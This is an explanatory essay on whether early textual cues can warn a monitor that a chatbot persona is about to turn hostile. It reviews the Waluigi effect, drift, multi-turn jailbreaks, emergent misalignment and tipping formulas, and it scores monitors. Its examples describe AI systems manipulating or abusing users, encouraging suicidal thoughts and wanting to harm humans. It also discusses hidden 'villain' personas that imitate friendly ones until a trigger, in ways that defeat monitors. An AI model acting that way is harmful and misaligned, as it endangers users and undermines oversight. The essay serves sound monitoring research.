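# Early textual signs that a language model persona will turn adversarial

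## What counts as a persona turning adversarial, and as a warning

A large language model is a program that continues text. In a chat product, it continues a conversation by writing its side in the voice of a character, or persona, with a typical tone, values and aims. Most personas are friendly or neutral. Occasionally one turns adversarial, meaning that it becomes hostile, deceptive or willing to help with harm, contrary to its earlier behavior. The question is whether the text before the turn contains signs that a monitor could catch in time. A monitor is a program or person that reads the conversation as it unfolds and can raise an alarm.

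In an invented example, a companion app offers a character named Gus, a retired gardener. For eight messages Gus and the user talk about tomato seedlings, and Gus is kind and a bit long-winded. In the ninth message the user mentions a weekend trip to a sister's house. Gus answers that the sister has never liked the user, that nobody else would put up with someone so needy, and that when the seedlings die it will be the user's fault.

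Anyone who rereads the conversation knowing how it ended will find lines that look like warnings. In his fifth reply, Gus asked who else the user talks to in the evenings, and in his seventh he wrote that the user was lucky to have him. These lines may have been warnings, but friendly companion characters may also write them all the time without anyone noticing, because nobody rereads the conversations that ended well.

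### How a chatbot comes to have a character

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this randomness, earlier text can show at most that the risk of a hostile turn has risen. For example, if the chance of a hostile reply is 3% once the user has mentioned the sister, about three in a hundred runs of the conversation from that point will turn hostile. The text before the reply is identical in all hundred runs, so no one could pick out those three by reading it.

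Conversations usually open with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company behind the product writes and the user often never sees. "You are Gus, a retired gardener" would go there. Then come the conversation's turns, each made of one user message and the reply to it. (This is "turn" in the counting sense, as in a board game, and has nothing to do with the "turn" in "adversarial turn".)

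*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers get a usable character from a text predictor. During pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting what people write requires some understanding of their aims and manners, so the model learns to write as many different personas. A developer can already get a crude assistant from this model by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the model on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. This produces the Assistant persona, the default character of a chat model. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains how a chatbot can have a character and later depart from it.

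After post-training, a model can still write as other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to make three openly available models write as 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. Role-play is writing as some other character because a user or a system prompt asks for it. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to drop its safety behaviour. Some jailbreaks use role-play, such as Anthropic's example of prompts that ask for an "evil AI" willing to comply with harmful requests. Others are multi-turn, meaning the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages, most of which look innocent.

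### Reversal, drift and the villain on request

Gus's ninth reply is a reversal, an adversarial turn that happens within a message or two. One proposed explanation for reversals is the Waluigi effect, the idea that building up one character also makes its opposite easier to elicit. Reversals are hard for a monitor to anticipate because nearly all the text before them still reads as friendly, and any warning has to come from that text.

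Persona drift is slower. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes it as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. Drift can become an adversarial turn, as it did in one conversation that Lu and colleagues ran with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model moved away from the Assistant persona over many messages and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

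But plenty of drift is harmless, so a monitor that detects drift has not necessarily detected danger. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of long coding sessions and asked the model unrelated questions at each point. When asked about its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a model typically said it had no preferences. After hours of debugging, it named Python and gave reasons. This change in tone is measurable but harmless. Drift can even make a model more cautious. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models playing assigned characters refused more unsafe requests as the dialogue went on, and came to resemble the same models with no character assigned.

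Now suppose the user had written, "Let's do a scene where you're a bitter old man who wants to stop me leaving," and Gus had produced the same ninth reply. This is not an adversarial turn, because the persona is still going along with what the user wants from the chat, as it did before, and the hostile aims belong to a part the user assigned. Marks and colleagues compare a child who bullies with a child who plays a bully in a school play.

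They also cite experiments that lend the comparison some support. Researchers trained models to slip insecure code into answers to ordinary programming questions, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm humans. Essentially the same training data no longer had that effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code. These experiments concern training rather than a single chat, but they suggest that a request changes what the same words imply about the character who writes them.

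The user's request does not excuse everything the persona does. If the user asks to end the scene and Gus keeps up the abuse, the persona has turned. If the "villain" supplies working instructions for a poison, they work outside the fiction too, and a persona that had refused such requests before has also turned. A monitor that reads only the latest reply will misjudge many of these cases, because the text that distinguishes them is earlier in the conversation or in a system prompt that the monitor may not have.

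### When a feature of the text counts as a cue

A cue is a feature of the earlier text that is more common before an adversarial turn than in comparable conversations without one. Suppose 60 of 100 companion conversations that turned adversarial contain a line like "you're lucky to have me". The line is useless as a warning if it also appears in 60 of 100 similar conversations that stayed friendly, a strong cue if it appears in 10, and a mild sign of safety if it appears in 80. A collection of only adversarial conversations can't distinguish these three cases, so it can't show whether the line is a warning, however striking the examples are.

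Researchers who study human conversation have a standard remedy. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined the talk pages where Wikipedia editors argue over articles. It paired each conversation that began civilly and ended in a personal attack with one that stayed civil, taken from the same talk page and as close in time as possible. The pairing keeps a touchy subject such as religion from being mistaken for a warning sign. The study used 1,270 paired conversations to compare how often markers such as direct questions appeared in the first exchange of those that ended in an attack and those that stayed civil.

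Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, did something similar for Diplomacy, a strategy game that players win or lose through negotiation. They matched each alliance that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length, at a similar stage of the game. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than their counterparts in the lasting alliances. Someone reading only the betrayals would have had no reason to suspect this positivity.

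Poor matching between groups can also create a false signal. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 multi-turn jailbreak attempts and turned each message into a list of numbers, so that a conversation became a path through space. Classifiers trained to tell from the path which attempts succeeded scored 0.991, on a scale (AUROC, explained below) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Almost all of that performance came from differences in length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Deleting the turn count from the data didn't help, because the total length of the path gave the same information. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only equal stretches of six turns, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. A live monitor couldn't achieve the higher score, because it doesn't know how long a conversation will last.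 Both groups were attacks, so even the lower score measures how well the classifiers predict which attacks succeed, not how well they tell attacks from ordinary chat.

Matching harmless and adversarial conversations on topic and length is better, though they can still differ in other ways. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a harmless counterpart to every jailbreak conversation, on the same topic and with about the same number of turns. They claim that only the way the conversation develops can then separate the two. That seems too strong, because a different system generated the attacks, and a detector might partly be learning to tell which system wrote each conversation.

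### How to score a warning

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, 20 of which contain an adversarial turn. It raises an alarm in 15 of those 20, and also in 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all conversations in which the event happens | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Recall | Share of the bad conversations that the monitor catches | 15 of 20, or 75% |
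| False positive rate | Share of harmless conversations in which the monitor raises an alarm | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 15 of 64, or 23% |
| Lead | Number of turns by which the alarm comes before the event | Event at turn 9: an alarm at turn 7 has a lead of 2, an alarm at turn 10 a lead of −1 |
| AUROC | Chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one | Bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1: the bad case wins 3 of 4 pairings, or 0.75 |

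Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, means little without the base rate, and it falls as the event gets rarer. In Ozmen and Majumdar's six-turn comparison, about 30% of alarms were correct, but random alarms would have been correct about 22% of the time, because roughly 22% of the attacks succeeded.

Most monitors produce a score after each message and raise an alarm once it passes a threshold. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes this setup for 13 models that forecast personal attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more cases, and catches them sooner, but raises more false alarms. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't show how a detector will behave at any one threshold, and it doesn't measure timing. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the conversation.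 A monitor that wrongly fires on 1% of turns, independently each time, has about a 40% chance of firing at least once in a harmless conversation of 50 turns.

Lead needs the most care. Yan and colleagues write it as

Lead = *c* − *t*,

where *t* is the turn of the first alarm and *c* is the compliance point, the first turn at which at least two of three separate classifiers judge the model's reply harmful. Their monitor reads the user's message before the model answers, so even an alarm with a lead of zero arrives in time to block the reply. A monitor that has to see the reply first gets no such grace.

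Research on human conversations measures a warning's lead in single comments instead of message-and-reply turns, and calls it the horizon. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) averages the horizon over the attacks that the forecaster caught. This is sensible, but a monitor that catches only one attack in twenty, ten comments early, still has a mean horizon of ten comments. Lead is only informative alongside recall and the false positive rate.

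### What the available studies measure instead

No study appears to have compared chatbot conversations in which a friendly persona turned hostile with matched ones in which it didn't, to measure how early the difference can be detected from the text alone. Most of the evidence concerns proxies for this change.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of Gus. One model played a user, with instructions to provoke a particular harm such as manipulation or control, and another played a companion and was not told about the test. Averaged over ten models, 28% of the seven-turn conversations turned harmful. In 84% of those, the first harmful reply came after turn 1, and in 44% it came after turn 3, so there is some earlier text to search for warnings. The paper's detector judges the latest reply instead. Its training data labels as safe every conversation that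 stops just before the first harmful reply, so a detector that fit those labels perfectly would flag nothing until the harm had occurred.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Each opens cleanly and has its first violation of the paper's design rules later on. Choosing conversations in which something went wrong suits the paper's purpose of testing how models reply, but finding cues would also require a matching set of conversations that stayed clean.

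Jailbreak studies measure harmful compliance, but a model can give dangerous instructions while remaining polite. The signs that precede compliance may also be in the user's steering rather than in the persona. SafeDream reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, so it is not a text-only monitor.

ContextEcho measures loss of the assistant's tone on a scale from 0 to 3, and the reply that named Python as a favourite language scored 0. The Wikipedia and Diplomacy studies have the best matching of these studies, but they measure attacks and betrayals by people. An editor who is about to lose patience may already be annoyed, and a Diplomacy player may have been planning the betrayal for a while, so their earlier words could reveal the annoyance or the plan. Whether anything comparable exists behind Gus's first eight replies depends on how models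 produce characters.

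## Theories of why a character reverses and whether it must show first

According to the best-known theory of persona reversals, a language model before a reversal has a range of characters who could all have written the conversation so far, and one of them is a villain. The model may therefore have no plan for its friendly messages to reveal, unlike a Diplomacy player who is planning a betrayal.

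### The Waluigi argument

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) proposed that building up a good-natured character in a language model makes its spiteful opposite easier to bring out. Nardo wrote the post after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had become rude and rebellious with some users. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Waluigi is Luigi's spiteful counterpart.

The argument starts from the premise that the next line of a dialogue depends on who is speaking, and the text so far usually fits several kinds of speaker. In Nardo's example, Alice tells a character named Bob that she hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Bob may hate croissants too, but in a novel that opened this way, he might well love them secretly and live under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast. The model's prediction is a weighted average of what these two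 Bobs would say next, and each new line shifts weight toward the Bob who was more likely to say it.

Nardo argues that the secret opposite gets much weight partly because rules tend to appear near violations of them. If a forum bans talk of pink elephants, its members have probably been talking about pink elephants. Opposites are also easy to specify, because describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing the traits in an existing description takes very little. And a story that introduces a hero usually supplies an antagonist with the reverse traits.

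The next step in the argument is that a hidden villain can write friendly lines as a pretense, but a true friend doesn't write villainous ones. A single hostile line therefore rules out the friend for good, while a friendly line rules out neither character. Nardo concluded that the villain is an attractor, a state that conversations fall into and don't leave, so any chat will end there if it goes on long enough.

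Nardo's evidence was a collection of Bing conversations in which the chatbot switched from polite to rude and never switched back. This is weak evidence for the asymmetry because people collected the conversations to show the chatbot misbehaving, so they had little reason to include ones in which it was rude once and then recovered. Some users probably also stopped after taking a screenshot of the rude reply, before the chatbot had a chance to switch back.

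Several steps of the argument are also open to doubt. One commenter on the post noted that fiction has many gruff but kind characters, and good people who pretend to be bad, so a hostile line doesn't quite rule out a friendly character. Nardo replied that such double agents probably carry little weight, and that a double agent who gives out forbidden information has still given it out. That reply seems right for the purposes of monitoring.

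The word "opposite" is also a problem because, as *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023) points out, many properties don't have one. The opposite of a therapist might be a client, or someone who covertly attacks your mental health. The opposite of Gus the gardener could be a man who poisons flower beds or one who resents the user. Anyone building a monitor to look for early traces of the opposite character would have to specify which opposite they meant.

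Nardo also argued that post-training can't remove hidden villains, since they behave well whenever someone is rating them. Another commenter objected that training strengthens only what comes up in it, so a villain whose lines never differed from the friend's would gain nothing over the friend. The dispute is about how much weight the villain has at the start of a conversation, and the usefulness of any warning sign depends heavily on that weight.

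### What a friendly history does to the odds

Commenters attacked Nardo's conclusion with a small calculation. Suppose the friend always says A, while the hidden villain says A or B with equal chance. Both start at 50%. An A is twice as likely to come from the friend as from the villain, so each A halves the villain's odds. After *n* A's in a row, the probability of the villain is

1 / (2ⁿ + 1).

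| A's so far | Probability of the villain | Chance that the next message is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| 2 | 1/5 (20%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| 5 | 1/33 (3%) | 1/66 (1.5%) |
| 10 | 1/1,025 (0.1%) | 1/2,050 (0.05%) |

Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%, because half of the time there is no villain to reveal. Nardo had in effect treated the risk per message as constant. A constant risk of 1.5% per message would add up to near certainty, but here the risk roughly halves with each message. Nardo accepted the point and wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable."

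A different commenter defended part of the original claim. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds ten messages, older A's drop out of it, and the villain's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025. If a villain who has said B also keeps saying B, then the turn eventually comes, the window fills with B's, and the friend never returns.

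At 1 chance in 2,050 per message, though, it takes about 1,400 messages to reach even odds. Current models read far more than ten messages at once, and with a window of thirty the villain's probability could fall to about one in a billion. These figures assume that the model weighs evidence perfectly. The commenter suspected that real models track one big piece of evidence better than many small ones. If so, a long friendly history would lower the risk by less than the table suggests.

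### When the villain gives himself away

The toy villain has only two moods, and while he says A he can't be told apart from the friend. But some of the A's could carry a cue, such as Gus's question about who else the user talks to in the evenings. After five A's, the odds of the villain are 1 to 32. If a line with the cue is ten times as likely to come from the villain as from the friend, it raises those odds to 10 to 32, a probability of about 24%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to 76%.

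Those figures assume a 50% starting probability of a villain, which is far too high for a commercial chatbot. If the probability starts at 1 in 1,000, five quiet messages lower it to about 1 in 32,000, and the tenfold cue raises it only to 1 in 3,200. An alarm raised at that point would almost always be wrong. For the alarm to be right half the time, a single cue would have to be tens of thousands of times more likely to come from a villain than from a harmless persona, and it's hard to think of a friendly line that would be.

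There is some reason to expect cues, because authors who write a twist usually plant subtle clues to it, as one commenter observed. A model that has learned from their stories should then give hidden villains slightly different lines from friendly characters. A human traitor's slip reveals an intention that was already there, but if the model happens to write an ambiguous line for Gus, it then predicts his next line partly from that one, which makes him more likely to turn out to be a villain. On this theory, the cue is partly a cause of the turn, and deleting it from the conversation should lower the risk.

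But the villain may also imitate the friend perfectly until he turns. Every friendly line is then equally likely from either character, so the text before the turn doesn't change the odds that the speaker is the villain. In that case, no monitor that reads only the text can give advance warning, because any early alarm would be just as frequent in conversations that stay friendly.

Nardo leaned toward this possibility in the comments, arguing that training had probably eliminated the careless villains who say B half the time. The remaining villains would be deceptive from the start, and each would have a different trigger phrase. If that phrase appeared in the user's message, a monitor that recognized it could still act before the reply, with a lead of zero. However, the monitor would be detecting the trigger, and the persona's earlier behavior would not have helped.

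Under this theory, access to the model's activations wouldn't reveal a secret identity either. The model computes its activations from the text, and there is no fact about which character it "really" is until the text determines it. The activations might contain the model's own estimate of how likely each character is, whereas a text-only monitor has to compute its own.

### Tipping as a competition between answers

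In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) treat a harmful shift as a competition between two regions of the model's internal space, one for desirable answers and one for undesirable ones. The two physicists at George Washington University propose this account without using the idea of a character.

Each region gets a vector, meaning a list of numbers. To find the desirable one, B, Johnson and Huo run six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", through the model and average the activations at the second-to-last layer. (A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the activations from the one before.) Six undesirable phrases, such as "The Earth is flat", give D in the same way, and the conversation so far gives C. The comparison uses dot products: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the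 results. The dot product is larger when the vectors point in similar directions and when they are long. The undesirable answer wins at once if C matches D better than it matches B, that is, if

C · (D − B) > 0.

If B wins instead, the model writes a desirable sentence, and that sentence joins the context. Here the account relies on attention, the part of the model that blends information from earlier tokens and gives more weight to those that match the current one. As desirable sentences accumulate, the blend becomes less like the original conversation and more like B. Usually this should keep the answer on track. But if B matches D better than it matches itself, each desirable sentence pushes the model closer to an undesirable one. The number of desirable sentences before the tip is approximately

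n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B)),

rounded up to a whole number. The table works through the three possible regimes in two dimensions. It takes B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5) from an illustration in Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*; the values of C, and the altered D in the last row, are invented.

| Regime | Condition | Example | Result |
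|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | C · (D − B) > 0 | C = (0.2, 0.2) gives 0.12 | The first sentence is undesirable |
| Delayed | C · (D − B) < 0 and B · (D − B) > 0 | C = (0.5, −0.6) gives −0.25 and 0.08, so n* = 2.46 | Three desirable sentences, then an undesirable one |
| Stable | C · (D − B) < 0 and B · (D − B) < 0 | Same C, but D = (0.7, 0.5), gives −0.35 and −0.08 | No tip |

In the delayed regime, a vector surprisingly matches another vector better than it matches itself, which can happen only when D is longer than B. Whether a model falls into this regime therefore depends partly on the lengths of D and B, each an average over six phrases that the researchers picked.

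The formula also describes how earlier content shifts the tipping point. In the paper's example, a conversation containing two stretches of material that lean toward D tips after one desirable output. If those stretches leaned the opposite way, the formula would put the tipping point after four desirable outputs. The user's contributions would then be as useful a source of warning as the persona's own lines.

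### How well the tipping formula has done

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Their three loaded questions were whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the tip would be immediate or delayed in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and question, without being tuned to individual models.

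That result is weaker than it sounds, because most tips in these tests were immediate and a forecaster could do well by always predicting "immediate". In the earlier test on six of the models, *Competition for attention* reports that the formula got 16 of 18 cases right, while always predicting "immediate" got 13. Even if the 18 cases were independent, a forecaster who is right 72% of the time would get 16 or more right by luck in about 9% of attempts. The cases aren't independent, because every model was tested on the same three questions. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, list both the imbalance toward immediate tips and the dependence between cases among their caveats.

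A more basic problem is that, in the immediate cases, the prediction and the outcome are nearly the same calculation. Johnson and Huo record a tip at the first generated token where the internal comparison favors D, and the forecast makes the same comparison after the model generates a single token.

They also checked the result against the text by having Claude, Anthropic's chat model, sort 704 generated sentences into desirable and undesirable. Their own manual labels agreed completely with Claude's. In 16 of 18 cases, this check and the internal measure agreed on whether an undesirable answer appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" is a correct answer, but it lies close to "The Earth is flat" in the model's internal space. A monitor built this way might similarly misread a companion who writes "I would never say that your sister doesn't care about you."

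The undesirable category was also broad, covering wrong, off-topic and garbled sentences as well as harmful ones. The seven models were plain text predictors with no post-training to play an Assistant, so they had no friendly persona to lose. When GPT-2, a small model from 2019, writes that the Earth is flat, it is making an error rather than turning adversarial.

It is unclear how far the mechanism extends to larger systems. Johnson and Huo ran a simplified version through a full transformer layer, the standard building block of these models, with 50 sets of random weights. Every run tipped within 12 steps, and 40 of them tipped at step five, one step later than the bare formula gives. This suggests that the other parts of a layer change when the tip happens but don't prevent it, at least when the vectors are set up to produce one. In a July 2026 paper, Huo and Johnson derive a version for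 any number of layers, in which additional layers preserve more of the original prompt and delay the tip.

The largest model so far is Llama-3.1-70B. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, found a direction in its activations that separates repetitive text from varied text. In 140 fresh runs, the average position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how repetitive the output was, and pushing the activations along it made the model repeat itself more. However, the study measured repetition rather than hostility, and it averaged positions over the same text whose repetition it scored, so the correlation doesn't show that the activations shift before the repetition appears. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, which tracks how Assistant-like a persona is, is closer to what a monitor would need to measure.

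Johnson and Huo followed the comparison through all 36 layers of Pythia-12B, the largest of their seven models, on the flat-Earth question. In the first few layers, it slightly favored the desirable answer. It then changed sign, and by the last layer it was 405 times its early size, compared with a 25-fold increase for a question about the capital of France. Raw word vectors at the input would therefore have given the wrong forecast. If this holds more generally, a text-only monitor that matches surface vocabulary will miss shifts that depend on how the model combines the words. To detect them, the monitor would need its own model to combine the words, and that model's vectors might differ from those of the model it monitors.

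Johnson and Huo (2026) call their account in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* "extremely simplified" and compare it to a paper plane, which seems fair. Their formula gives a definite, checkable reason why a run of good output might end abruptly, but the tests don't yet show that hostile turns in chat models happen for that reason.

### Collapse instead of a hidden villain

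Both accounts so far assume that the model can write a coherent character and that it moves from one kind of output to another. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent can deteriorate. They studied models given further training (fine-tuning) on insecure code, as in the experiments that Marks and colleagues cite. The usual explanation for the resulting hostility is that the training shifts the Assistant toward darker characters that the model can already write.

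There is good evidence for a shift of that kind. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the activations that researchers can strengthen or weaken to make a model more or less misaligned. Costa and Vicente argue that collapse may happen alongside this shift, and they test for signs that a change of character alone wouldn't produce.

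Models from four families played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each persona answered each question ten times, with the randomness set very low. The experiment compared each family's original model with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and a control fine-tuned on secure code.

After the insecure training, the personas gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after the secure code and 73% after the insecure code. The personas also became less consistent, which Costa and Vicente measure as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers. Consistency fell by 75% on average, but it also fell by 60% in the control, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself.

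The size of the contradictions separates the two conditions better. Answers that varied mostly moved by a single point after secure training, but more often by two or more after insecure training. In the insecurely trained GPT-4o, repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with 2 in the control and none in the original model. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four families did detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 simple lookup questions without an error.

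Costa and Vicente's results suggest that these models are not simply playing a villain in every role. When they asked the original models to play openly toxic characters, those characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecurely trained models, with no role assigned, mostly rated everything high. In the Qwen3 family only, they also recorded activations for 1,000 personas and estimated the number of independent directions along which those activations varied. At the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change in the control. Shifting every persona equally toward villainy would not have changed the number. However, the average difference from the control across all layers was only half a percentage point, and the comparison used one training run per condition.

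The evidence for some loss of consistency is fairly good, but it comes from models that further training had already damaged. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. It is still unknown whether a long or stressful chat can cause a temporary version of the same collapse, and these experiments weren't designed to test that.

### How much lead each account allows

The tipping account, in its basic form, allows the least warning. In the immediate regime, the forecast arrives with the first token of the bad answer. In the delayed regime, *n*\* counts sentences within one reply, so a monitor might stop the reply partway through but would get no warning in earlier turns. This would fit with work on critical windows, short stretches of an answer in which its outcome is settled. Johnson and Huo propose recomputing the forecast at every turn, which could give earlier warning if C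 drifts toward D gradually. However, their test on chat logs used message labels rather than the vectors the forecast depends on.

Another difference is that every friendly message makes a turn less likely in the toy calculation, whereas every desirable sentence brings it closer in the delayed regime. Researchers could test this by counting how often personas turn on the next message after 5, 20 or 50 friendly ones. A rising rate would count against the simple mixture of friend and villain, but a falling rate would be harder to interpret, because the riskiest conversations would turn early and leave the safer ones behind.

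If personas collapse, the sign to look for is inconsistency, such as Gus praising the user's sister in one reply and dismissing her in the next. An ordinary transcript hides most of this because it contains only one reply per turn. A monitor allowed to query the model could generate each reply ten times and compare the results, still using only text. It would probably raise many false alarms, because the harmless control also lost a lot of consistency. The toxic persona feature has sometimes revealed a bad training run before the model's sampled answers did, but it comes from activations rather than text, and it is a warning to developers about the model as a whole.

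The mixture account allows anything from the longest lead to none at all, depending on how well the villain pretends. Suppose a monitor catches a cue he lets slip. If he says B half the time, he will reveal himself two messages later on average. If he says B only once in twenty messages, the average lead is twenty turns, and his quiet messages barely lower the odds that he is a villain. A monitor therefore does best against a patient villain who makes small mistakes and worst against a patient one who makes none. Most villains in a model's training text make small mistakes, because their authors wanted readers to be able to find the clues in retrospect.

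## Experiments on how readers foresee plot twists

A clue that readers notice in hindsight is useful to a monitor only if someone who didn't know the ending could also have used it. Psychologists have studied what people anticipate partway through a story, and computer scientists have begun running similar tests on language models. These studies all use fiction, where an author has usually arranged the clues, so they measure a proxy for the foresight a chatbot monitor would need.

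### What people predict as a story unfolds

In Alfred Hitchcock's film *Marnie*, a thief takes off her shoes to creep past a cleaner and puts them in her jacket pockets. The camera cuts to the shoes as they start to slip out. The psychologists Bezdek, Foy and Gerrig asked people to think aloud while they watched this scene and three other suspenseful excerpts, and viewers predicted that a shoe would fall. Gerrig and Wenzel point out in *The role of inferences in narrative experiences* that a full forecast of the scene requires the viewer to infer that the shoe will drop, how loud it will be, whether the cleaner will hear it over other noise, and whether she will then turn around.

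Hitchcock's close-ups made the first step easy, and the instruction to think aloud may have prompted predictions that viewers wouldn't otherwise have made. People predict less without such help. Gerrig and Wenzel describe a classic experiment by McKoon and Ratcliff in which readers saw a sentence about an actress who suddenly falls from the 14th story. Readers automatically inferred only that something bad would happen, though anyone who stops to think will conclude that she dies. More specific predictions require more specific text. When a story had dwelt on the soft, unblemished metal of a new car, readers who learned that a rock had hit the door tended to infer a dent, not just damage.

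A prediction as vague as "something bad will happen" would be enough for a monitor, which doesn't need to identify the kind of abuse that is coming. But when an actress is in mid-air, the disaster is already under way, whereas Gus asking who else the user talks to in the evenings is at most a hint.

Grimes-Maguire and Keane, in *Expecting a Surprise?*, tested how strongly a story has to hint at its ending for readers to anticipate it. They gave 36 people 18 very short stories. In one, John is drinking coffee, feels unwell and sneezes, and the coffee spills on the carpet. Each story had different versions, which varied only in the second sentence. Beforehand, 15 other people had read the complete stories and rated how strongly each version predicted its ending. In the experiment, readers rated how surprising they found the ending, and a computer timed how long they spent on it, because people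 read a sentence faster when they have anticipated what it describes.

| Type of second sentence | Example | Predicts the ending (1–7), rated with the ending in view | Surprise at the ending (1–7) | Reading time for the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cue | The cup is balanced on the armchair | 6.05 | 2.81 | 3.11 seconds |
| Vague cue | John puts the cup down | 4.22 | 3.82 | 3.30 seconds |
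| No cue | John starts to read the paper | 1.74 | 4.44 | 3.45 seconds |

The vague cue made the ending less surprising, but it didn't reliably make people read the ending faster than no cue. A second experiment, with 59 students, compared the vague cue with a version that then cancelled it by having John walk off to turn on the television. Reading times were again nearly the same (2.10 and 2.13 seconds), but fell to 1.87 seconds with the explicit cue. Readers seem to have predicted the spill only when the cue was explicit.

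Reading time is a coarse measure and could miss a faint suspicion. Still, the contrast between the columns is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect warning signs by rereading. The 15 raters, who could see the ending, rated the vague cue above the middle of the scale for predictive strength, but people who read the same cue without the ending showed no clear sign of having used it. Someone who rereads Gus's first eight replies after reading the ninth is in the same position as the raters.

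People's ratings of how surprised they were don't reliably show what they had foreseen either. In *Making Sense of Surprise*, Maguire, Maguire and Keane gave each student four descriptions of the weather. One stated that it rains one day a week, and another that high pressure would bring clear, sunny weather over the next few days. The students considered rain the next day about equally unlikely after both descriptions, at 15% and 16%, but rated it far more surprising after the sunny forecast, at 5.2 out of 7 versus 2.6. These averages leave out 23 of the 84 students, whose probability estimates suggested that they had misunderstood the question. Maguire and colleagues argue that surprise reflects how hard it is to fit an event into what a person already believes. A user who says that Gus's outburst wasn't very surprising may mean only that it was easy to explain once it had happened.

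Readers keep unexplained details in mind. In *Waiting for Brandon* (2009), Gerrig, Love and McKoon wrote stories that mention a character by name without explaining who the character is. For example, a volunteer named Anton remarks that working for Lawrence will count toward his degree. Another version explains that Lawrence is a senator. The experimenters interrupted the story with a name and asked readers whether it had already appeared. Readers recognized Lawrence's name fastest when they still didn't know who he was. Not knowing also disrupted their processing of the text that followed his introduction.

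An open question keeps a detail easy to recall, which should help a reader connect it with later events. But the question doesn't reveal what those events will be, and it only helps if the reader notices it. Gerrig and Wenzel point out that any text leaves an unlimited number of questions open. If a man holds a gun to a prisoner's head, hardly anyone wonders what type of chair the prisoner is sitting on. Gus's question about the evenings passes for small talk, so readers may not see it as a mystery.

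Readers' preferences about the outcome matter too. Rapp and Gerrig wrote a story about Jerry, who oversleeps and arrives late for a chemistry exam. Some readers learned that he had studied hard, and others that he planned to copy from his neighbors. Readers still took account of how much exam time he had left, but they were slower to read an outcome they didn't want. A user who has grown fond of Gus may be similarly slow to take in a sign that something is wrong, which would be one reason not to rely on users to spot such signs themselves.

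### Three readers of one murder

A better reader may catch a clue that most readers miss. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) presents a mathematical model of detective fiction based on this difference between readers. Writers in the genre use "fair play" to mean that a story should be hard to solve but give the reader a real chance.

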